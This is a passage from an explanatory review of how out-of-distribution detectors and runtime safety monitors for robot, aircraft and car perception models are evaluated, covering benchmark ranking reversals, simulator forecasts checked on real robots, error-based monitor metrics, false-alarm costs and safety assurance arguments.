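For these four, the order on ImageNet-1K is exactly the reverse of the order on the other two datasets. They are a striking selection, but rankings also tend to reverse across eight detectors with published scores on all of these datasets. Kendall's tau between ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100 is −0.43, and between ImageNet-1K and MNIST it is −0.57. With ImageNet-200, which has fewer classes but similar photographs, it is 0.86.

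De la Jara and colleagues trace the reversals to two kinds of evidence, level and sharpness. A vision-language model gives each class name *c* a similarity ℓ*_c* to the image. The *level* is the highest similarity, max ℓ*_c*, and the *sharpness* is the level minus the average similarity, max ℓ*_c* − mean ℓ*_c*.

Suppose one image has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to "chair", "person" and "door", and another has 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. Both have a sharpness of 0.07, but the first has a level of 0.30 and the second has a level of 0.20. MCM gives both images the same score because it converts similarities into shares, which don't change when the same amount is added to every similarity. MaxLogit uses only the level, so it rates the second image as more unusual.

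Which score detects unusual images best depends on the dataset. An ordinary ImageNet photograph matches one of 1,000 class names much better than the rest, so MCM, which measures how much the best match stands out, works well. For photographs of 200 bird species, the strength of the best match is far more useful, and MaxLogit, which measures it, misses 2% of the unusual images compared with MCM's 23%. Even normal satellite pictures and line drawings don't match any one class name much better than the others, so MCM is close to guessing on them.

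The number of classes also affects how methods compare. In tests on subsets of ImageNet, MaxLogit fell further behind MCM as the number of classes grew. A ranking based on 1,000 classes may therefore not hold for a robot that has five.

NegLabel depends on a third kind of evidence. It compares the image with thousands of extra words from WordNet, a database of English words, that should not match the known classes. For CIFAR-100 and MNIST, about 90% of the words it chose were the same ones it had chosen for ImageNet, although the words that help on ImageNet make results worse on MNIST's digits.

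De la Jara and colleagues address this by converting the detector's own score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among normal images and using whichever is most suspicious. On their main tasks, this reduced the gap between the best and worst of five detectors from 29.9 points to 3.3. The choice of detector then matters much less, which would help someone who cannot test many detectors on real hazards.

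The study used no robot recordings. It also changed the normal images, whereas the corridor robot's evaluator wants to keep those fixed and change only the source of the unusual ones. The study is good evidence against picking a detector from an ImageNet leaderboard, but it can't show whether detectors rank in the same order on web photographs of hazards as on hazards in the corridor.

### Accuracy often does carry over

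The evidence is more encouraging for the other use of a test set, which is to measure the accuracy of the perception model itself. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar images. On several pairs of datasets, the classifiers that did better on one also did better on the other, and the points fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation:

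Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + *b*,

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is −0.5. A classifier with 90% accuracy on the old images would get 78% on the new ones, and one with 95% would get 87%. The order stays the same while both scores fall. To predict how far a new classifier will fall, an evaluator needs *a* and *b*, and estimating them takes labeled images from the new place.

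The pattern held for satellite images, wildlife camera images, new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and computer-generated images of household objects. For the household objects, the model had to estimate each object's pose, which is also a common task for robot arms.

The link between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images was weaker for some digital corruptions and for microscope images of tissue from different hospitals. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which some models that did better on familiar images did worse on unfamiliar ones. A misleading association, like the one between waterbirds and water, can cause this.

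These results are consistent with the reversals among detectors. The classifiers all learned the same labels, and those labels still include a correct answer for each new image. None of the labels in the corridor robot's model is correct for a ladder, and training doesn't determine what score a ladder should get, so detectors that use different evidence can disagree about it completely. The robot's makers therefore have better reason to use public images to choose between two chair recognizers than between two hazard detectors.

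### Forecasts checked on real robots

Some researchers have used edited or generated images to predict how often a robot will fail, and then run the robot to check the prediction. They measure a policy, the network that turns camera images into movements, by how often it completes a task. A prediction can correctly rank a raised table as worse than a person standing nearby and still be wrong about how much each one lowers the success rate.

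In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied two policies that picked up objects with a robot arm. They considered twelve changes: three colors of light, three colors of table, four distracting objects, a person nearby, and a different table height. For each change, they used an image generator to make 100 edited images from the opening frames of ordinary recordings. They then flagged the edited images whose internal features in the policy were too far from those of ordinary images.

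Both policies normally succeeded about 65% of the time, so the threshold flagged about 35% of ordinary images. The predicted success rate under each change was the share of edited images it did not flag. For instance, if it flagged 80% of the blue-light images, the predicted success rate would be 20%.

More than 500 trials on the real arm followed, with at least 20 for each policy and change. Some outcomes were hard to predict. In one example, moving the table by a few centimeters cut the success rate from about 65% to 10%, while having a person stand nearby made almost no difference.

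As a check, the researchers repeated the forecasts with real camera images of the changed scenes instead of edited ones.

| Policy | Images used for the forecast | Order (Spearman) | Average error in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Edited | 0.8 | 10 points |
| Hybrid | Real | 0.6 | 20 points |
| Plain diffusion | Edited | 0.7 | 19 points |
| Plain diffusion | Real | 0.8 | 21 points |

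The real images did no better overall than the edited ones. They were at a disadvantage because there were only about 20 per change, but the comparison suggests that the editing was not the main weakness. Majumdar and colleagues also acknowledge that an unusual image doesn't always lead to a failure.

They describe an error of 19 points as roughly what noise would produce with 20 trials. That seems generous, because even at a true success rate of 50%, where noise is greatest, the success rate measured over 20 trials would differ from the true rate by only about 9 points on average. The forecast for the hybrid policy was therefore about as accurate as the trials could show, but the forecast for the plain diffusion policy was less accurate than that.

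The order of the forecasts was useful on its own. The researchers collected about 100 new demonstrations under each of the three changes with the worst forecasts for the hybrid policy, and used them to train it further. Its success rate under those changes rose two- to sevenfold. The policy also improved under the other light and table colors, for which they had collected no new demonstrations.

This method uses only the start of each attempt. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses a video generator, fine-tuned on robot recordings, to predict what happens next. The generator takes the first frame and the robot's planned movements and produces the frames that should follow. The policy reacts to those frames as if they came from its cameras. After eight seconds, a person judges whether the task succeeded.

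The Google DeepMind team edited the opening frame to add a colored cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. They then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props, as closely as they could. For their best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance least, the cloth more and the new object most. It also showed one of the reasons, which was that the robot reached for a familiar banana when told to pick up a pink brush.

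The team scored the order with the mean maximum rank violation,

MMRV = (1/*n*) Σ*_i* max*_j* |*R_i* − *R_j*| × [the forecast puts *i* and *j* in the wrong order],

where *R* is a real success rate and the bracket is 1 if true and 0 if not. Unlike Kendall's tau, it penalizes a swapped pair more when the real success rates are far apart. The result was 0.06, where 0 is perfect. For four conditions, a single swapped pair with real success rates 12 points apart would give that value.

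The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, was 0.86. The simulator's forecasts were consistently too low, but the correlation doesn't measure that kind of error and would be just as high if every forecast were 20 points too low. The order is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because four conditions have only 24 possible orders.

Several newer simulators order policies well, but their errors in size go in different directions. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with real outcomes for 12 combinations of policy and task, while two other simulators reached only 0.26 and 0.54. The line through its results is

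predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5,

in percentage points. A policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would look like one that succeeds 19% of the time, and a 90% policy would look like an 84% one. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both simulators tested made tasks look too easy, though with only five real attempts per policy and task.

The best agreement comes from *PrimeSim* (2026), which ranked eight policies in the same order as a conventional physics simulator, with scores that differed by 2.8 points on average. It was not compared with a real robot. A rival video model had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 but scored the three strongest policies 12 to 18 points too low, so it would be least reliable for choosing between the best candidates.

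How a simulator is trained affects its accuracy. *Physical Canvas* (2026) raised the average correlation with real success from 0.60 to 0.89 by adding information about the scene's physical state to the training. *PlayWorld* (2026) reached 0.88 by training on a robot's unsupervised play, and did better than simulators trained on human-directed play.

If a simulator's errors are consistent, an evaluator can correct for them. With the ProWorld line, a forecast of 50% would correspond to a real rate of about 48%, and a forecast of 20% to about 12%. But the correction also has to hold in the new condition, and it may not. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared six simulators with a real G1, a humanoid robot, on sweeping up trash and collecting clothes, and found that the most accurate simulator depended on the task.

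The figures for these newer simulators compare policies and tasks, not unusual scenes. The best evidence that edited images can predict the effect of unusual conditions therefore still comes from the two Google DeepMind studies of robot arms at tables. Those studies predicted whether the robot would complete its task, but did not rank hazard detectors.

### One robot, the same detectors, three test sets

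None of these studies tests the same detectors on web photographs, edited frames and real hazards for a single robot. Such an experiment could start from the Lugano group's *Hazards&Robots* recordings, which show 20 kinds of anomaly in real corridors. An evaluator could paint the same kinds of object into the normal frames and look for web photographs of them at similar sizes. The main comparison would have to leave out a few kinds of anomaly, such as a tilted camera, that have no obvious equivalent on the web.

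All three tests should use the same normal frames, with harmless web photographs and harmless edits as controls.

Thirty detectors would be much better than ten, because the tau between two unrelated rankings typically differs from zero by about 0.25 with ten detectors and only about 0.13 with thirty. The detectors should also differ in the evidence they use, since the scores of thirty versions of one method would tend to rise and fall together.

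The evaluator could then compare the rankings from the web and edited test sets with the ranking from the real hazards. The agreement between rankings from two halves of the real videos would show how close a match to expect.

To test forecasts of how much performance drops, the evaluator would also need recordings from a building on another campus. Some hazards need more footage too. To test on puddles, for example, the evaluator would have to go back, pour water and record it.

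## Does an unusual image matter if the robot still gets it right?

Suppose the corridor robot recognizes a chair in the dark but misses another in daylight. All three kinds of test set would label the dark image unusual and the daylight image normal, because they label images by where they came from or how someone edited them. An OOD detector that rejects the dark image and accepts the daylight one gets a perfect score, even though the robot has discarded a correct answer and is about to hit the chair it missed.

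Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that evaluators should label images by whether the perception model gets them wrong. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it handles correctly,

*D* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)},

where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer and Ω(*x*) is the right one. Any other input is out of model scope (OMS), whatever its origin. A runtime monitor, which accepts or rejects the model's answers while the robot works, should reject OMS inputs and accept the rest. An OOD detector with a threshold is one kind of monitor, and evaluators can score it either way by changing the labels in the test.

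### Ten frames scored by error

In this invented example, a perfect OOD detector monitors the corridor robot, which has trained only on daytime images.

| Frame | Origin | Model's answer | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | ID | right | accepts |
| Closed door | ID | right | accepts |
| Person walking | ID | right | accepts |
| Chair by a window | ID | right | accepts |
| Chair behind a glass partition | ID | wrong | accepts |
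| Empty corridor at night | OOD | right | rejects |
| Chair at night | OOD | right | rejects |
| Person at night | OOD | wrong | rejects |
| Stepladder, labeled as floor | OOD | wrong | rejects |
| Dog, labeled as chair | OOD | wrong | rejects |

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for such a monitor. In their simplest form, each is a share of all the frames:

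- Safety gain is the share of frames with a wrong answer that the monitor rejects, here 3/10 = 0.3.
- Residual hazard is the share with a wrong answer that it accepts, here 1/10 = 0.1.
- Availability cost is the share with a right answer that it rejects, here 2/10 = 0.2.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.4, the model's error rate without a monitor. The detector has an AUROC of 1, but it misses one in four of the model's errors and rejects two correct answers.

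A monitor that rejected exactly the four wrong answers would have a safety gain of 0.4 and no residual hazard or availability cost. As an OOD detector, it would have a mediocre AUROC of 0.70, counting ties as half, because it would flag only three of the five unusual frames and would also flag one of the five normal ones.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do, and the full definitions allow for this. The evaluator estimates how much each answer, once accepted or rejected, will affect safety and the robot's progress, rather than just counting errors. If missing a person is ten times as bad as any other error in the table, the detector removes 12 of 13 units of hazard, or 92%, whereas by count it removes three errors in four. Safety gain can be negative, because a false alarm can do harm, such as when the robot stops in a doorway that people are using to escape a fire.

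### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and Delmas's group tested how often networks classify OOD images correctly or in-distribution images incorrectly. They paired each of three image classification datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN) with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with digitally altered images, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. With two networks, this gave 54 combinations.

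The researchers knew where every image came from, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the network's errors it would reject. In the median case with new classes, it missed more than 7% of these errors, all of which were on ordinary images. It missed a larger share when the OOD images were altered or adversarial.

The 7% depends heavily on how many unusual images the test contains. One of the networks classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it would get about 630 out of 10,000 wrong. If the test also has 10,000 images of new classes, the network must get all of those wrong too, which makes 10,630 errors. A perfect OOD detector would miss the 630 errors on ordinary images, or 5.9% of the total. With only 100 images of new classes, there would be 730 errors and the detector would miss 86% of them. Most robots see far more ordinary frames than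 unusual ones, so an even mix probably makes OOD detection look more useful than it would be on a working robot.

Rejecting every altered image can discard many correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of the CIFAR-10 images, the network they tested got 80% of them right, so a detector that rejected them all would discard four right answers for every wrong one. At four times the brightness, accuracy fell to 38%, and rejecting every image would make more sense.

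Scoring six monitors by error also changed how they compared. Outside-the-Box, which rejects an image if the image's internal features fall outside the ranges found in training, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching OOD images. An evaluator choosing a monitor by its OOD results could easily have overlooked it.

These percentages come from tiny images and from networks built well before 2025, so they are a poor guide to a current robot. A more accurate network makes fewer mistakes on ordinary images, which would reduce the share of errors that a perfect OOD detector misses.

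### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They trained a small object detector to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and separated three kinds of problems: inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD), OOD inputs inside it, and errors on ordinary inputs.

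The ODD required clear daylight, a fully visible runway, and an aircraft within a cone-shaped approach path reaching 3 nautical miles from the runway. The training images came from LARD, a public dataset made with Google Earth Studio. Of its 12,212 training images, 7,868 (64%) were inside the cone. The researchers removed the rest before training. Had they used the whole training set to define "in-distribution", more than a third of the images would have shown conditions in which the system was never meant to work.

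They then built a monitor for each source of trouble. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the cone, without using the image. The OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The OMS monitor examines the network's internal features for each box the network draws, and rejects features unlike those of correct detections.

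The first test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that did not appear in training. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, drew an extra box or placed its box too loosely. The last column of the table is the safety gain divided by the share of all images that the monitor rejected.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejected images that were errors |
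|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

The network was wrong on 20% of the images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would score 20% in the last column. The OOD monitor hardly improves on that. The ODD monitor does little better, because the network was wrong on 22% of the images outside the cone and 20% of those inside it. The OMS monitor has nearly the same safety gain as the others but less than half their availability cost.

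Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors but also rejected 39% of the correct answers. Dario and colleagues take the combined safety gain as a sign that the monitors complement one another. They do catch different errors, but three independent monitors with the same individual catch rates would together have caught about 51%. The researchers conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

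The second test used 15 altered versions of each image, made by applying brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise at three severities each. The table shows four of the 15 versions, with results as percentages of all images.

| Alteration | Network wrong | OOD monitor: errors rejected | OOD monitor: right answers rejected | OMS monitor: errors rejected | OMS monitor: right answers rejected |
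|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, medium | 26.1 | 19.9 | 58.7 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1 | 42.1 | 57.9 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Gaussian noise, large | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

The OOD monitor left no residual hazard under defocus blur and heavy noise because it rejected every image. Rejecting them all makes sense when the network is wrong on 82% of the images, but less sense when it is right on 58%.

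The OOD monitor rejected 79% of the images with medium fog. That is a good result if the aim is to catch unusual images, but the network was right on three-quarters of the images the monitor rejected. The makers could still defend those rejections, because fog is outside the stated ODD and the aircraft was not supposed to land by camera in it.

Under heavy noise, the OMS monitor caught fewer errors than random rejection would have. It rejected 13% of the images, and the network was right on 64% of those, even though it was right on only 18% overall. This is probably because the monitor examines only the boxes the network draws, so it has nothing to examine when the network misses the runway altogether.

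*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) uses a nearly identical term with a different meaning. It calls an image "out-of-model-scope" if the network's internal features lack the runway structure that its predictions rely on, whether or not the answer is wrong. The study's detector for such images had an AUROC of 0.96, but the test only compared crops that contained the runway with crops that left out all four of its corners. The labels therefore depended on how the researchers had made the images, not on the network's errors.

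### When a wrong answer does no harm

Sinha and colleagues extend the objection by pointing out that an error by the perception model may not affect the robot. In one of their examples, a delivery drone that fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed is much less likely to crash than one that fails to detect a nearby tree. A drone may also cope with one missed frame but not with ten in a row. They say it is often unclear how a method's results on datasets of unfamiliar content will affect a working robot.

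The robot also needs a fallback, an action to take when its monitor raises an alarm. A drone that lands after every alarm may come down on a busy road. Sinha and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test the monitor and the fallback together on complete tasks.

*EmbodiedIntentBench* (Bhattacharjya, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much image-level scores can differ from task success. A simulated drone searches a warehouse for six people. To complete a mission, it has to find enough of them several times, report them by a deadline, limit its false detections and keep some battery in reserve. The table gives results for four of the nine perception setups. Recall is the share of visible people that each setup detects when it processes every image.

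| Perception setup | Recall | Missions completed, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, two views combined | 0.875 | 1 |
| YOLO11s, whole image | 0.818 | 12 |
| YOLO11s, image in tiles | 0.807 | 14 |
| YOLO11s, tiles with adjusted brightness | 0.797 | 6 |

The last two setups had almost the same recall, but one completed 14 missions and the other 6. The setup with adjusted brightness failed mainly because it made too many false detections. The setup with the best recall took 6.9 seconds to process each image, but a new image arrived every two seconds, so it processed only about a quarter of them. It also used too much battery power in half of the missions.

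Recall does not measure false detections or speed, so an evaluator who had also measured precision and processing time might have predicted much of this. The 16 missions are not independent, because they reuse four recorded flights with two sets of requirements and two battery levels. The people in the warehouse were also not OOD images. The experiment supports testing whole tasks, but it does not show how often an OOD detector with a good score would fail to help a robot.

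A monitor also takes time to run. In a related search task, one strategy completed 41 of 72 missions and another completed 38. When Bhattacharjya and colleagues ignored the images that the drone missed while its computer was busy, the order reversed: the first strategy completed 45 and the second 48. An OOD detector tested on stored images can process every image however slowly it runs, which could hide the same problem.

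### The cost of false alarms

Researchers commonly set a monitor's threshold so that it accepts 95% of the model's right answers, as Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) note in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* A camera running at 30 frames a second records 108,000 frames an hour. If nearly all of them are normal and the monitor rejects 5%, it raises about 5,400 false alarms an hour.

Neighboring frames are similar, so the alarms would come in bursts. If an average burst lasted one second, or 30 frames, the corridor robot would stop once every 20 seconds. To limit the robot to one such stop in an eight-hour shift, the monitor could reject no more than 0.0035% of normal frames.

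Most alarms would be false even if the monitor were good at finding hazards. Suppose the robot meets one hazard an hour and sees it for eight seconds, or 240 frames, and the monitor flags 95% of those frames. That gives 228 correct alarms an hour alongside the roughly 5,400 false ones, so only about 4% of alarms are correct. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove isolated mistakes, but a patch of sunlight can keep causing false alarms for as long as it stays in view.

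A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors, and it is hard to choose a threshold without knowing what will go wrong. Dang and colleagues compared ways of choosing it for 24 monitors and nine kinds of threat, again on small-image datasets. Thresholds worked best when tuned on examples of the same threat used in the test, and less well when tuned on ordinary images plus the other eight kinds of threat.

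Without examples of the threat, the researchers found it best to tune on ordinary images alone and to maximize

√(share of errors rejected × share of right answers accepted).

This gives equal weight to both shares. It caught more errors than the 95% rule but also rejected more correct answers, so on the corridor robot it would raise more than 5,400 false alarms an hour.

### Labels and retraining

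The best argument for labeling by origin is that the labels take little time to make and stay valid when the model changes. Someone who puts a ladder in the corridor can mark the whole recording as unusual in a few seconds. To find the perception model's errors, somebody has to mark where the floor, walls, doors, chairs and people are in each frame. The list of errors also applies to only one model. After retraining, the robot may recognize the chair behind the glass but start to miss chairs with high backs, and a monitor that caught 80% of the old errors may catch far fewer of the new ones. Guerin and colleagues warn that their three measures hold only for the model and conditions tested.

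However, the right answers stay valid when the model is retrained. Once someone has marked the frames, a program can run the new model on them and list its errors with little extra work. Origin labels can also go out of date, because the ladder is no longer OOD once the makers add ladders to the training set.

Labeling mistakes can make it harder to prove a very low error rate. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) consider a car that must miss no more than 0.2% of stop signs. To show this with 99.99% confidence on 100,000 test images, the network must miss fewer than 149 signs. If one label in a thousand may be wrong, and each wrong label could hide a miss, it must miss fewer than 64.

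Some methods try to avoid relabeling everything. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, train a monitor to predict perception errors from conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast. Its rules are readable, and when the perception model changes, developers can update the monitor instead of building a new one. However, they still need labeled images to find out where the model makes errors.

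Another monitor, D3M, needs no labels from the place where the model is deployed. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes how it uses disagreement between models to detect changes that reduce accuracy while ignoring harmless ones. Its guarantees depend on certain assumptions, and its detection rate varied noticeably between runs. Because D3M detects whether a model's overall performance is deteriorating, it might help the corridor robot's makers decide when to retrain, but it would not show whether the model's output for a particular frame is reliable.

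Evaluators can also combine the two kinds of label. Researchers rarely include OOD images in tests that score monitors on how well they detect the model's errors, but Guérin and Delmas's group recommends doing so. If the corridor robot's evaluator records each frame's origin and whether the model got it wrong, they can use the same test to count the errors the monitor catches on ordinary and unusual frames separately.

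### No sample of everything else

Safety engineers often have to support a numerical claim, such as the 0.2% limit for stop signs. They can collect a representative sample of signs on German roads, where the car in the example is supposed to drive, then count the misses and measure how many of them a monitor catches. If the monitor catches 85 of about 200 misses, the measured rate is 42.5%. Kläs and colleagues calculate that the engineers can then claim a rate of at least about 30% with 99.99% confidence.

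The engineers cannot do the same for everything outside the car's intended conditions. The car might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs, and the list of such possibilities has no end. Nobody can draw a representative sample from it. Kläs and colleagues therefore assume the worst, that the network fails every time it is used outside its scope. If this happens in 0.05% of uses, the permitted failure rate inside the scope falls from 0.2% to about

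(0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) = 0.0015, or 0.15%.

An OOD detector might catch many of the out-of-scope cases, but the engineers can't justify an estimate of how many. They can measure its false alarm rate on German roads and compare it with other detectors on particular OOD datasets, but a 95% detection rate on those datasets doesn't show that it would catch 95% of everything outside the scope.

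A check for one known cause, by contrast, reduces the out-of-scope risk by an amount engineers can calculate. Suppose half of the out-of-scope cases occur because the car has left Germany, and its satellite positioning detects 99% of these. The engineers can then subtract 49.5% of the out-of-scope risk, which raises the permitted failure rate on German roads to about 0.17%. Similarly, the corridor robot's makers could subtract the risk removed by a light sensor that stops the robot in the dark, if they know how often the lights fail and how reliably the sensor works.

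Kläs and colleagues still recommend installing OOD detectors as a last line of defense against problems that nobody anticipated, but they advise against counting on the detectors when calculating whether the car meets its 0.2% limit.
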